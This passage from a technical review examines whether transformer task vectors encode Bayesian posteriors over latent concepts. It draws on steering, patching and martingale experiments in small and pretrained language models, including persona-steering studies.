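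Markov chains are more informative, because the correct prediction depends on how the task combines with the current state. Evidence for one task might make state 2 more likely after state 1 but less likely after state 4. If the transformer's hidden state held only the prediction, the effects of task and current token on it would interact rather than simply add. Yan and colleagues found that, of the variance explained by task and token, such interactions accounted for 2% at layer 2 and 13% at layer 3, but 42% and 51% in the last two layers. So the middle layers seem to represent the task largely separately from the prediction, and the last layers seem to convert the task into a prediction. This fits the practice of extracting task vectors from middle layers.

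A good match between weights and posterior is also weaker evidence late in a sequence, because the posterior is then close to 0 or 1 and any set of tidy clusters would match it. The best evidence comes from changing the weights.

### Setting the posterior by hand

Yan and colleagues chose random weights for the three tasks, replaced the task part of the hidden state with the weighted average of the task vectors, and left the rest of the state unchanged. In the dice example, weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 would put the task part at (0.5, 0.1), and the model should then assign a probability of 0.41 to a six. If it acted only on the most probable task, it would assign 0.60.

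They compared the model's predictions with the correct ones for the chosen weights using the KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. The intervention reduced the divergence from 0.11 to 0.03 for dice and from 0.23 to 0.06 for Markov chains. For regression, the root-mean-square error fell from 2.8 to 1.1, which is still sizeable because the outputs of a regression task with random weights typically have a magnitude of about 2.4.

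Later layers therefore respond to mixtures of tasks, at least approximately. In the Markov model, steering towards only the most probable task left a KL divergence of 0.092, compared with 0.062 for steering towards the mixture. The mixture's advantage is moderate, but the comparison meets most of the requirements of the graded-uncertainty test described earlier. A vector that only pushed the model towards suitable outputs would not be expected to produce the right probabilities at intermediate points.

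One could object that any vectors in the same plane might steer the model equally well. Yan and colleagues checked this in the Markov model by keeping the plane and changing the corners:

| Vectors used for steering | KL divergence from the intended prediction |
|---|---|
| None | 0.233 |
| The measured task vectors | 0.062 |
| Rotated by 30 degrees | 0.075 |
| Rotated by 60 degrees | 0.112 |
| Two task vectors swapped | 0.143 |
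| All three assigned to the wrong tasks | 0.198 |
| Rotated by a random angle (average of 12) | 0.143 |

Swapping two vectors in the dice example would change the intended 0.5 for A and 0.3 for B to 0.3 for A and 0.5 for B, and the probability of a six would fall from 0.41 to 0.35. Relabelling concepts is harmless if the later layers use the new labels, but here they still used the old ones. The failure after the swap shows that those layers use a particular assignment of directions to tasks.

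How the vectors were estimated mattered less. In one version, Yan and colleagues rescaled each component by its variation within tasks, and in another they clustered the hidden states without task labels. Both methods matched the posterior as well as the class averages did, and the clustered vectors steered the model equally well. But the clustering had to compare states with the same current token. Otherwise, differences between tokens got mixed up with differences between tasks, and steering left a KL divergence of 0.093.

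They also proved that a state of this form is enough for Bayesian prediction, under conditions such as linearly independent task and token vectors. Two more transformer blocks could look up each task's prediction for the current token, weight it by that task's posterior probability, and convert the sum into output scores. The evidence that trained networks do something similar comes from the interventions, not the theorem.

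### Tasks that were not in the training data

With only three tasks in training, a model never has to handle a new one. Yan and colleagues therefore trained more models, drawing 90% of the training sequences from three major tasks and the other 10% from up to 1,024 minor tasks. They tested these models on newly generated tasks.

A model can predict a new die from the rolls alone. If all possible dice are equally likely beforehand, the correct probability of face a is

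(n_a + 1)/(t + 6)

where n_a counts how often a has appeared in t rolls. After the rolls 6, 6 and 2, this gives a six a probability of 3/9, or 0.33, while the posterior over dice A, B and C gave 0.49. This is the coin formula from earlier, extended to six outcomes. Both predictions are Bayesian, but one uses a prior over three known dice and the other a prior over all dice.

The models' predictions were closer to those based on the training tasks when there were few minor tasks, and closer to those based on counts when there were many. The standard-size Markov model changed at about 150 minor tasks. Yan and colleagues traced the change to the amount of data per task. When they held each minor task's share of the data constant, the model kept relying on the training tasks even with 256 minor tasks. Widening the network delayed the change but did not prevent it.

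The count-based predictions don't use the triangle. Three task vectors span only a plane, which has too few dimensions to represent every die smoothly, because a die has five free probabilities. Yan and colleagues formalize this argument, and found that models trained on many tasks put the information about new tasks in directions nearly perpendicular to the plane. In 128 dimensions, even random directions are nearly perpendicular to a plane, so they followed one Markov model through training. At first, the directions that mattered for new tasks overlapped with the plane five to nine times as much as random ones would, but the overlap fell to chance level as the model learned to handle new tasks.

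They then suppressed one set of directions or the other. The table shows how much of the benefit of context the models lost, averaged over the middle layers:

| Experiment | Task plane suppressed: major tasks | Task plane suppressed: new tasks | Other directions suppressed: major tasks | Other directions suppressed: new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | 211% | 12% | 4% | 96% |
| Markov chains | 132% | 13% | 2% | 100% |
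| Linear regression | 84% | −1% | 3% | 85% |

Suppressing random directions instead caused a loss of only 2–3%. Losses above 100% are possible because Yan and colleagues subtracted more than the whole component, which can push the hidden state to values it never takes on its own. The exact sizes of the losses therefore mean little, but the contrast between major and new tasks is clear. Researchers can steer the models within the triangle, and the models also need it in ordinary runs on the major tasks.

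For dice, the directions used for new tasks mostly contain the current token in early layers and the frequencies of the faces in later ones. In the Markov model, the later layers contain the frequencies of transitions from the current state. These are sufficient summaries, like the tally among the candidate encodings listed earlier, and they determine the posterior over all dice without listing each die's probability. In the regression model, the directions track the predicted answer and hardly reflect the estimated weights, but Yan and colleagues looked for only two directions, which can't hold six weights.

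A single model can thus encode what it has inferred in two different ways. A task vector for a familiar task marks one corner of the posterior. A new task has no such corner, so a vector extracted from the same position would have to carry something else, such as counts. But the two encodings aren't fully separate. The part of a new task's hidden state that lies in the plane partly reflects that task's transition frequencies, so it appears to record which known tasks the new one resembles.

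### Bracket strings

Yan and colleagues also looked for a case in which their description fails. Here the task was one of the 16,796 balanced strings of ten opening and ten closing brackets (a shorter balanced string is "(()())"). The brackets appeared in order at random positions among unrelated tokens.

Here even the first property failed. At some points in the string, the task and the last three brackets explained almost none of the variance in the hidden states. The number of brackets still open, an obvious short summary, explained only 16–42%, while the complete sequence of brackets so far explained 96–98%. A simple classifier distinguished the 35 possible sequences of seven brackets with 98.6% accuracy.

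Yan and colleagues conclude that the model memorises the sequence and forms no compact belief state. This is a problem for task vectors, because the state does not settle towards a fixed vector for each string with only a local correction. It is less clearly a problem for the latent-concept reading. After "(()", every string that begins differently has posterior probability zero. Different beginnings therefore always give different posteriors, and a state that records the beginning also determines the posterior over strings. The result does contradict the assumption that a model must represent a posterior as a short list of weights on a few directions.

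Dependence on more than one previous token doesn't cause this failure by itself. For Markov chains in which the next state depends on up to ten previous ones, most of the description still held if the token term covered all the relevant tokens. But some chains with only two possible states still showed a noticeable interaction between task and tokens.

### When task vectors form during training

In Yan and colleagues' experiments, the tasks required clearly different predictions. Han and colleagues examined what happens as a model learns to separate tasks. They trained a 12-layer transformer on regression problems with 16 inputs, only four of which affected the output. The relevant inputs formed one of four possible groups, and the group was the latent task. Working out the weights takes about four examples when the group is known, but may take up to 16 when it isn't.

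At first, the hidden states for the four groups overlapped, and the model behaved like a general method for 16 inputs. Then the states for one group separated from the rest, and its error dropped sharply. The other three groups separated later, and their errors dropped then too. Han and colleagues call the separation "task encoding" and the use of a suitable method "task decoding", and conclude that the two develop together.

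They tested this by replacing a layer-5 state with the average state for a group. At the end of training, the correct group's average improved predictions, and any other group's average made them much worse. At the intermediate stage, swapping states among the three groups that had not yet separated had little effect. The model at that stage distinguished only two cases, although the data contained four.

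Two variations show that a model doesn't form a vector for every latent variable a researcher defines. When groups shared some of their inputs, the model's states for those groups remained partly mixed even at the end of training. When Han and colleagues mixed several families of regression problems, such as linear and sparse linear ones, the model performed well on most of them, but its states for different families overlapped heavily. Removing attention heads suggested that it used much the same method for these families. If one method handles two tasks, representing them separately does little to improve predictions. So a missing task vector isn't evidence that the model failed to learn the task. A clear task vector reflects a distinction that is useful for prediction.

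These results are compatible with the Bayesian formula, but a model that selected one group would give similar results. Han and colleagues patched in whole averages, one group at a time, and did not test whether intermediate states have the right probabilities.

*Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* shows how weak such vectors can be when the tasks form a continuum. A three-layer transformer learned regression with six inputs and new regression weights for every prompt. With an injected vector and no examples, its squared error was about 0.25, compared with 1.2 for guessing without information about the task. Ordinary in-context learning did better than the vector. When the prompts had an additional token between input and output, like the arrow in Hendel and colleagues' prompts, the researchers found no task vector.

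Deeper models often had less distinct task vectors, possibly because they could work out the answer directly from the examples in a single run. The vectors were clearest around the point where more examples stopped helping, and became less clear in longer prompts. A posterior that kept getting sharper would not explain this loss of clarity, which makes more sense if the model spreads the information over several places once it has enough.

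Adding a second term to the training objective strengthened the vectors. The term penalises wrong answers when the model has only the query and the injected vector, so training favours putting the task information in one chosen place. The injected vector then worked about as well as many examples, and ordinary in-context learning remained about as good as before. Standard training evidently doesn't require a single complete task vector, even when the network can form one. This fits the earlier defence that a concept might be spread over several positions or layers.

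### Forcing the information through a bottleneck

If inferring the latent concept were the key to good in-context learning, a model built to do so should have an advantage. Mittal, Elmoznino and colleagues (2024), in *Does learning the right latent variables necessarily improve in-context learning?*, tested this with a transformer divided into two parts:

1. One transformer reads the demonstrations and compresses them into a short vector of fixed size.
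2. A separate network receives this vector and the query, and predicts the answer. It can't look at the demonstrations.

An ordinary transformer can compare the query with each demonstration and use the answers of similar ones, without inferring a rule. The bottleneck prevents this because everything the predictor learns about the task has to pass through one vector. It enforces the division between inferring a task and applying it that Hendel and colleagues thought they saw in ordinary language models.

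Mittal and colleagues compared this design with standard transformers of the same size on regression, classification and reasoning tasks. The reasoning tasks included solving visual puzzles from intelligence tests and predicting gene activity after researchers switched off certain genes. On data like the training data, the two designs did about equally well, with standard transformers usually slightly ahead. On less familiar data, the bottleneck gave no general advantage. For example, all the models did much worse when the regression queries were spread three times as widely as in training.

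A linear decoder could nevertheless recover the true latent variable from the bottleneck in most tasks, with exceptions such as complex nonlinear regression. Training the bottleneck to contain the true variable made little difference. But performance on unfamiliar data improved greatly when Mittal and colleagues replaced the predictor with the correct formula, which for linear regression multiplies the inputs by the inferred weights and sums the results. The models had inferred the weights but had learned an approximation to the formula that was inaccurate for large inputs. Nonlinear regression was again an exception, probably because the latent variable, the weights of a neural network, was too hard to infer.

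Good predictions and correct inference therefore provide little evidence for each other. A standard transformer can match the bottleneck model's accuracy without any comparable vector, and a vector can contain the right concept while the rest of the network uses it badly. So when injecting a task vector fails for certain queries, the fault may lie in the layers that apply it.

Mittal and colleagues also searched for components that they could change to give the model a different latent variable. They found them in the bottleneck, where the changes produced the predictions that the new variable required, but not in standard transformers. Yan and colleagues succeeded with standard transformers, but their models had three recurring tasks, while Mittal and colleagues' had to handle a wide range of latent variables. Together, the results suggest that a standard transformer forms a manipulable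 task representation when it has a few familiar tasks to choose from, but doesn't reliably form one otherwise.

Even the bottleneck vector doesn't have to contain a posterior. For linear regression scored by squared error, the best prediction depends only on the posterior mean of the weights, so the vector needs to hold only that mean. As in the earlier coin example, very different posteriors can lead to the same prediction. A linear decoder that recovers the true weights can't show whether the vector also contains the uncertainty.

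### Concepts with several continuous coordinates

Many concepts vary continuously, so a triangle with one corner per concept does not represent them well. *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (Tang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of regression tasks whose weights vary only along r directions in a much larger input space. The weights are w = Uβ, where U contains the directions and β contains the task's r coordinates. The demonstrations give an r-dimensional Gaussian posterior over β.

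The data can determine the subspace but not the coordinates within it. For any rotation R, UR and Rᵀβ describe the same task as U and β, since (UR)(Rᵀβ) = Uβ. Tang and colleagues prove that U is identifiable up to such rotations if the tasks vary in all r directions and the input distribution is known. This is an exact case of identifiability up to relabelling. A single task vector can't identify the subspace, because it takes many tasks to reveal all its directions.

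They applied the idea to Llama 3 8B, using prompts built from factual relations. Accuracy fell when they corrupted the prompts so that the demonstrations no longer had a consistent relation. Restoring a subspace of about 70 of the 4,096 dimensions from the original run recovered 78.8% of the lost accuracy, while restoring all the other dimensions recovered none. Swapping in the coordinates of another relation moved the answers towards that relation, and random subspaces of the same size had little effect.

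This is good evidence that a small part of the hidden state carries the task, and swapping relations is close to an interchange intervention. But the theory concerns regression, and Tang and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't prove how a transformer works internally. The main results measure recovered accuracy and redirected answers, both of which could occur without the coordinates moving with the evidence as a posterior over β would.

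### The same measurements in pretrained models

Yan and colleagues looked for the triangle in 12 pretrained models from seven families, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They used 12 of Todd and colleagues' word tasks, such as antonyms and translation into French, and made a vector for each task from prompts with 20 demonstrations. They then fitted weights to the hidden states of new prompts.

In a test with five tasks, the right task had the largest weight only 18–32% of the time after one demonstration, where guessing would give 20%. After four demonstrations, it had the largest weight at least 97% of the time. After 20, it always did, and its weight averaged 0.94–0.96.

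The final values are unsurprising, because the vectors are averages over prompts with 20 demonstrations, and new prompts of the same kind should land near them if the tasks form clusters. The early values matter more, and they don't look much like a posterior. A single pair such as "go: went" already points strongly to the past tense over French or plurals, so an ideal learner should do much better than chance after one demonstration. A weight near 1 also doesn't guarantee good performance. In Llama 3 8B, the weights always identified the task after 20 demonstrations, but the model's median accuracy on the first token of the answer was 8%, though the strict scoring may explain part of this.

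Yan and colleagues also tried artificial tasks, such as writing a word twice ("run: runrun"). In 11 of the models, the hidden states for these tasks lay almost entirely outside the space spanned by the 12 task vectors, as in the small transformers. The exception was Gemma 3 4B, in which even the hidden states for ordinary prose overlapped considerably with that space. But the hidden states for a familiar task that wasn't among the 12 might also lie outside the space. Without testing such a task, the result doesn't show that the models treat new tasks differently from known ones.

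In a further experiment, the latent variable was a persona, a setting taken from *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. The prompts listed statements that a person with a certain character might make, and Yan and colleagues fitted weights for three personas to a hidden state in Llama 3.1 8B. For prompts with statements from a psychopathic persona, the results were:

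| Statements in the prompt | 0 | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on the right persona | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.95 |

The weight rises steadily, as a posterior should, but more slowly than it would for a simple Bayesian learner. After 16 statements, the right persona's weight is about three times that of each rival. If every statement were equally strong evidence, the ratio after 64 statements would be 3⁴, or 81, and the weight would be 0.98 instead of 0.73. The final rise to 0.95 may be partly because the persona vectors came from prompts with 128 statements.

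When Yan and colleagues mixed statements from two personas, the weight changed almost in proportion to the share of each, as an average over the statements would. A posterior over two personas would normally switch much more sharply. If each statement favoured its own persona by 2 to 1, then 24 statements from one and eight from the other would give odds of 2¹⁶, or 65,536 to 1. If a model allowed for people with mixed characters, its posterior could follow the proportions, but then the concept would be the mixture and not one of the original personas. The weights did correlate strongly with the model's answers in a related test with yes-or-no questions.

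Yan and colleagues call their evidence from pretrained models observational because they did not change the weights and check the predictions. They call the persona result qualitative support for posterior alignment. That description is reasonable for the steady rise but harder to defend for the speed of the rise.

Some advantages of the small models disappear in natural language. Researchers define each vector with their own task labels, and "antonym" may not be one of the categories that the model uses. Clustering without labels worked in the Markov model, but the researchers knew that there were three tasks and which token to hold constant. The number of concepts is also limited, because reading a unique set of weights from K task vectors requires at least K − 1 dimensions. Three tasks need only two dimensions, but with a hidden state of 4,096 numbers the method can handle at most 4,097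 concepts, even if the state represents nothing else. A language model that distinguishes more concepts would have to represent its posterior differently, for example by combining a smaller number of shared features.

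## Tests of belief updating in pretrained language models

The correct posterior for a pretrained model is unknown, but researchers can check whether the model's outputs respond to evidence as a posterior would. Several of these tests also use injected vectors, so they help show how such vectors affect a model's beliefs.

### Examples and steering in one equation

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues make the Bayesian interpretation of steering precise in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They consider a target concept c, such as a psychopathic persona, and its complement c′, which covers every other way of answering. For a prompt x with N examples of the persona, they propose that

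log [p(c | x) / p(c′ | x)] = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

- b is the log prior odds, the value without examples or steering.
- m is the steering magnitude, the multiple of the steering vector that the researchers add to a hidden state.
- a is the increase in log odds for each unit of m.
- γ is the evidence from the first example.
- α, between 0 and 1, determines how quickly further examples lose weight.

If each example were equally strong, independent evidence, Bayes' rule would make α zero. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues added the discount because earlier studies had found that models' predictions improve as a power of the context length. The steering term comes from the assumptions that a hidden state is a sum of nearly perpendicular concept directions and that the log odds of a concept rise linearly as its direction gets more weight.

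The persona becomes more likely than not when the log odds reach zero, which happens at

N* = [−(a·m + b) / γ]^(1/(1−α))

Suppose that b = −4, γ = 1, α = 0.5 and a = 1. Without steering, the crossover is at 4² = 16 examples. One unit of steering raises b from −4 to an effective −3, so the crossover moves to 3² = 9 examples. The table gives the probability of the persona for these values:

| Examples | No steering | m = 1 | m = 2 |
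|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| 25 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.95 |

### Persona and sentiment experiments

The main experiments used five personas: psychopathic, Machiavellian, narcissistic, morally nihilistic, and convinced that life has no meaning. Each prompt gave up to 128 questions with the persona's answers, then asked whether a new statement was something the model would say. To make a steering vector, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues took the average hidden state for questions with the persona's answer and subtracted the average for questions with the opposite answer. They added the vector at the one layer where steering worked best.

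Another task used financial news sentences with the labels "positive", "neutral" and "negative" swapped, so the model had to learn the new assignment. The steering vector for this task pointed from the usual labels to the swapped ones.

For each model and dataset, they fitted the four constants to 725 average probabilities, covering 25 numbers of examples and 29 steering magnitudes. They then repeatedly left out about three neighbouring magnitudes and predicted them from the rest. The correlations between predicted and measured values were:

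| Model and task | Behaviour | Crossover points |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, five personas | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, five personas | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma 2 9B, five personas | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, personas | 0.98 | |
| Llama 3.1 8B, traits the model already favours | 0.87 | |
| Llama 3.1 8B, swapped sentiment labels | 0.96 | |

These figures are impressive for four constants, but the test was fairly easy. Most of the left-out magnitudes lay between magnitudes used for fitting, and the examples and persona stayed the same. Most curves also run from near 0 to near 1, so many S-shaped formulas would correlate strongly with them.

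More informatively, the two effects add up, so a given amount of steering shifts the log odds about equally whether the prompt contains no examples or dozens. This holds only up to a steering magnitude of about 3 for some personas and 1.5 for others. Beyond that, the model's answers drifted back towards 50/50 even after many examples, whereas a more extreme prior should have made the persona nearly certain. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues suggest that strong steering pushes hidden states outside the region where the model represents the concept linearly. Steering had no clear effect in another model, Phi-4-mini.

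### Prior, evidence or push

The equation gives the same predictions whether we group the steering term, a·m, with the prior or with the evidence. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues call it a change in the prior because it is the same for every input, but independent evidence also adds a constant to the log odds. In the worked example, one unit of steering multiplies the odds by e, or about 2.7. A sentence in the prompt that is 2.7 times as probable under the persona as under its complement would have the same effect.

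It does rule out one version of the evidence interpretation, in which steering acts like a fixed number of extra examples. With the same constants, five more examples add 1 to the log odds when the prompt already has four, but only 0.58 when it has 16. The effect of steering doesn't shrink like this as the prompt gains examples.

A constant shift needn't involve beliefs either. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, analysed a simplified language model whose next-token scores are a linear function of its hidden state. Adding a vector to that state changes a given token's score by the same amount for every prompt. They proved that the total probability of the words associated with the target concept follows an S-shaped curve as steering gets stronger. The proof assumes no prior and no inference about a concept, so the S-shape alone is not evidence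 of belief updating.

However, the vector can't have produced the persona results just by promoting one answer word. The persona's answer was "Yes" for half of the statements and "No" for the rest, so a vector that only promoted "Yes" would have helped on the first half and hurt on the second. Later layers must have combined the vector with the content of the statement.

The one-concept model also leaves out steering's side effects on other concepts. *Stories in Space* (2026) tracks a model's beliefs about concepts such as happiness as it processes a story, and reports that steering towards sadness also changes the belief in anger. A vector with such side effects isn't just a change to one concept's prior.

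### Does the equation reconcile the two readings?

The equation is consistent with the Bayesian account and the steering reading taken together, but it doesn't support the latent-concept reading, because a vector that doesn't change with the examples can't encode the posterior. The vector in the equation also comes from contrasting answers to single questions, not from a series of task demonstrations, so it isn't a task vector in the sense used here.

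An exploratory experiment addressed the question more directly by extracting vectors from prompts with different numbers of examples. The vectors became much longer after the first example and then grew slowly in most layers. Their direction also changed abruptly with the first example. When Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues rescaled all the vectors to the same length, those from prompts with examples worked less well than the original vector. They describe this weaker effect as counterintuitive and don't explain it.

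If a vector's length encoded the strength of the belief, rescaling would remove the difference that the latent-concept reading predicts. The rescaled vectors should then have worked equally well, so the weaker effect of some suggests that those vectors also contained more material unrelated to the persona. A better test would keep the vectors' original lengths. In the worked example, a vector from 16 examples should then add 4 to the log odds of an empty prompt, and one from four examples should add 2.

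Another reason for caution is that the equation was fitted to averages. Each fitted value is a mean over 100 randomly chosen sequences of examples, which can hide all-or-nothing behavior in individual runs. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that their equation describes averages better than individual runs. A task vector comes from the hidden states of individual runs, so the smooth curves are weak evidence of what any one of those states contains.

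For now, the equation mainly redescribes steering, though in useful units. It measures belief by the model's answers and doesn't show that examples and steering change the same internal quantity.

### Prompts that contain several tasks

Xiong and colleagues found that models can have mixed beliefs about the task in a single run, which they call task superposition. They gave GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Qwen 1.5 72B prompts with 20 examples of each of three or four tasks in random order. In one of the four sets of tasks, the examples gave the sum of two numbers in digits, English, French or Spanish. After one such prompt, the four correct answers to "91 + 83" had probabilities of 52%, 22%, 13% and 11%. In all four sets, every model typically gave noticeable probability to the answers of at least two tasks.

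This result counts against the selection version of the latent-concept reading, in which the model acts only on the most probable concept. The posterior version can explain the unequal probabilities, because the model may have a higher prior for sums in digits. Different models also favoured different tasks, and some tasks, such as giving a word's last letter, received almost no probability.

The way the outputs follow the mixture is harder to explain. Xiong and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model on eight tasks, each copying one particular character from a string of eight. Every training prompt contained only one task. On test prompts that mixed two tasks, the model's output probabilities roughly matched each task's share of the examples.

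A posterior over single tasks would not produce proportional outputs. The eight characters were all different, so one example identified the task and ruled out a second example from any other task. Even if the learner allowed for some errors, its posterior would strongly favour the task with more examples, as with the mixed personas. Proportional outputs make sense for a learner whose prior includes mixed prompts, but the training data gave no basis for such a prior.

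Averaging over the examples would produce the same pattern. Xiong and colleagues prove that a seven-layer transformer could perform several tasks at once by checking which task fits each example, averaging the results and using these averages to weight each task's answer. Each weight is the share of examples that fit the task, not a posterior probability. The proof does not show that trained transformers work this way.

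They also extracted task vectors from Llama 3 8B with Hendel and colleagues' method. Vectors from mixed prompts lay between the vectors for the separate tasks, roughly where the proportions of examples would put them. This was in a two-dimensional projection chosen to separate the tasks, so it leaves out most of what the vectors contain. To test whether such intermediate positions produce mixed outputs, they injected combinations of two single-task vectors:

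v = λ · v₁ + (1 − λ) · v₂

The model then gave probability to both tasks' answers, and changing λ moved the balance between them. But it gave more probability to irrelevant answers than after mixed prompts, and the balance followed λ less closely. For translation into German and Italian, irrelevant answers had a large total probability, though the two correct translations were usually the most likely individual answers. Xiong and colleagues conclude that combining vectors can produce task superposition but doesn't fully explain it. Some of the information about the mixture may be elsewhere in the network, or the model may not represent a mixture as a weighted average of two vectors.

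### Comparing whole output distributions

Most studies judge a task vector by accuracy, which depends only on the model's top answer. Kwon and colleagues instead compare all the label probabilities with those the model gives when the demonstrations are in its prompt. Their measure is the average KL divergence over queries:

d = E_x [ KL( P_demonstrations(· | x) ‖ P_vector(· | x) ) ]

For example, suppose a model with demonstrations gives "positive" a probability of 0.70 for a favourable review. With one vector it gives 0.95, and with another 0.68. Both vectors lead to the right answer, but only the second closely preserves the model's uncertainty, with a divergence of about 0.001 compared with 0.32 for the first.

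Kwon and colleagues calculated d for four extraction methods on four classification datasets, using Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They ran each method with 20 different sets of 30 demonstrations. Lower d correlated with higher accuracy, and most correlations were stronger than −0.6. Some correlation is to be expected, because the models were usually accurate when given demonstrations, so a vector that leads to similar predictions should be accurate too.

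They then designed a method to make d small. For 256 unlabelled queries, they recorded the final layer's hidden state with and without the demonstrations. Using ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients, they fitted a matrix W that predicts the difference from the state without demonstrations. For a new query with hidden state h, the task vector is Wh, and the model computes its answer from h + Wh. The table gives average accuracy on eight datasets:

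| Method | Llama 2 13B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Query alone | 59.2% | 63.5% |
| Function vector | 60.0% | 66.8% |
| Hendel and colleagues' task vector | 69.4% | 70.8% |
| State vector | 70.2% | 70.4% |
| Linear map | 79.5% | 75.5% |
| Demonstrations | 83.0% | 82.7% |

On Llama 3.1 8B, the linear map also had the lowest d on every dataset. Despite this result, Wh resembles the prediction p(y | x, D) in the Bayesian formula more than the latent concept z or its posterior. Wh changes with each query, so only W could represent the task. And because the map acts on the final layer, no later layers remain to apply a concept to the query, so any such application must already be part of Wh.

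Kwon and colleagues also transferred vectors from a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters to one with seven billion. The smaller model judged whether sentences are subjective with 90% accuracy using the transferred vectors, compared with 76% using demonstrations in its own prompt. Vectors that help this much can't be a record of what the smaller model inferred from those demonstrations. The larger model was worse than the smaller one at classifying questions from demonstrations, and on that task the smaller model reached 71% with the transferred vectors, compared with 84% with its own. The transferred vectors seem to carry the larger model's predictions, even where that model is weaker.

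Matching a whole distribution is still a stricter test than accuracy, because the vector has to reproduce the model's uncertainty and errors as well as its correct answers. Steering the model with arbitrary strength would usually fail this test. But even a perfect match would not identify what the vector encodes, because different posteriors can give the same prediction, as in the earlier coin example.

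A task vector might encode the posterior or only reproduce the model's current predictions. To test this, researchers could inject the vector and then add further demonstrations to the prompt. If the vector encodes the posterior, the new demonstrations should change the predictions just as they would if they followed the original demonstrations. A vector that only reproduces the current predictions would not necessarily lead to the same changes.

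### Is in-context learning Bayesian at all?

All these tests compare models with a posterior that may not exist. The martingale property that Falck and colleagues tested requires a model's forecast for the next item to equal its forecast for any later item, given the same data D:

p(next item = z | D) = p(k-th item from now = z | D)

When a model generates the items in between itself, it learns nothing new about the world, so its forecasts shouldn't change on average. Take the coin with three heads in four tosses and a probability of 2/3 for the next head. If the learner imagines another head, its forecast rises to 5/7, and if it imagines a tail, the forecast falls to 4/7. The average is

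2/3 · 5/7 + 1/3 · 4/7 = 2/3

as required. A learner whose forecasts moved to 0.8 and 0.6 would average 0.73, and would have become more confident in heads without seeing another toss.

The link to latent concepts comes from a theorem by the statistician Bruno de Finetti. Items are exchangeable if their order makes no difference to their joint probability. In that case, there is a latent variable that makes the items independent once its value is known, and the forecasts are posterior predictives for it. Exchangeable forecasts have the martingale property, so a model without it can't have such a latent variable. A model with the property might still make forecasts that aren't exchangeable.

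Falck and colleagues gave six models, from Llama 2 7B to GPT-4, sequences of coin tosses, draws from a bell curve, or patient records listing a symptom and a disease. The models continued the sequences many times, and the researchers compared the continuations with those of a Bayesian reference model:

- After 50 coin tosses, most models stayed within the expected range for another 25, though GPT-4 often didn't. Over another 100, violations were more frequent.
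- For the bell curve, every model but GPT-3.5 clearly failed the main test.
- For the patient records, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both deviated from the reference.

They also measured how quickly uncertainty about the coin's bias shrank with more data. It shrank more slowly than the Bayesian rate in Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5, while Mistral 7B and the largest GPT-3 came closer to that rate.

Small errors can add up over a long continuation. If a model has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step, it has a 63% chance of going wrong at least once in 100 steps. For this reason, Falck and colleagues used short continuations where possible. In the usual task-vector experiment, the model answers a single query, so failures over 100 self-generated items matter less than failures at the start.

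The conclusion that in-context learning isn't Bayesian also depends on exchangeability. A Bayesian learner can violate the martingale property if it expects order to matter, for example because it expects a hidden state to change as the text goes on, as in the hidden Markov models of Xie and colleagues. We have no particular reason to expect a language model to treat a list of coin tosses as exchangeable, since lists that people invent tend to alternate too often. The violations therefore rule out a fixed concept with interchangeable demonstrations, which papers on task vectors usually assume, but they don't rule out every Bayesian account.

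### Replies to the martingale tests

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, applied the idea to ordinary multiple-choice questions by having a model answer the same question repeatedly, with its earlier answers in the prompt. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Starting with five independently sampled answers in the prompt removed most of the drift.

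Kim and colleagues point out that settling down is necessary for the martingale property but not sufficient. The early drift also lowered accuracy on commonsense questions, from 78% when the model was asked directly to 50% when they took its answer from the long sequence. Adding the five sampled answers brought accuracy back to 78%. Because the model conditioned on its own answers to one question, these results provide little evidence about how it infers a task from demonstrations.

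Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that language models are not exact Bayesian learners for exchangeable data. They measure how much worse the models' predictions are by their KL divergence from the correct posterior predictive. After 256 binary observations, the divergence was 0.020 bits per prediction for Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.011 bits for the 14B version. With four possible symbols, it was 0.039 and 0.022 bits. These divergences are small compared with the one bit of entropy in a fair coin toss.

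A non-Bayesian rule could come just as close after so much data, so Chlon and colleagues also compared the models with a rule that predicts each symbol from its frequency so far. After four observations, the models were much closer to the Bayesian predictions than to the frequency rule's, but that rule is a weak comparison at that point because it gives unseen symbols a probability of zero. The models were about as close to a rule that adds one to each count as to the Bayesian predictions. The add-one rule is Bayesian, as in the coin formula, but a program can follow it without representing a posterior.

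Linear regression was a better test, because a posterior over the slope makes predictions less certain for some inputs than for others, while a single best estimate does not. The models' predictions were closer to the full Bayesian predictions than to those from a single best estimate in 86–95% of cases, and their uncertainty correlated with the correct uncertainty at 0.57 to 0.83. This is evidence that the models do more than select one best-fitting rule.

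Chlon and colleagues found that much of the sensitivity to order comes from how transformers encode position. When they restarted the position numbers at each demonstration in Qwen 2.5 7B, the variance between orderings fell by a factor of about 21, though predictions became slightly worse. Small transformers without any position encoding gave the same predictions for every order. So a model's summary of the evidence could be reasonable apart from the distortion its position encoding introduces.

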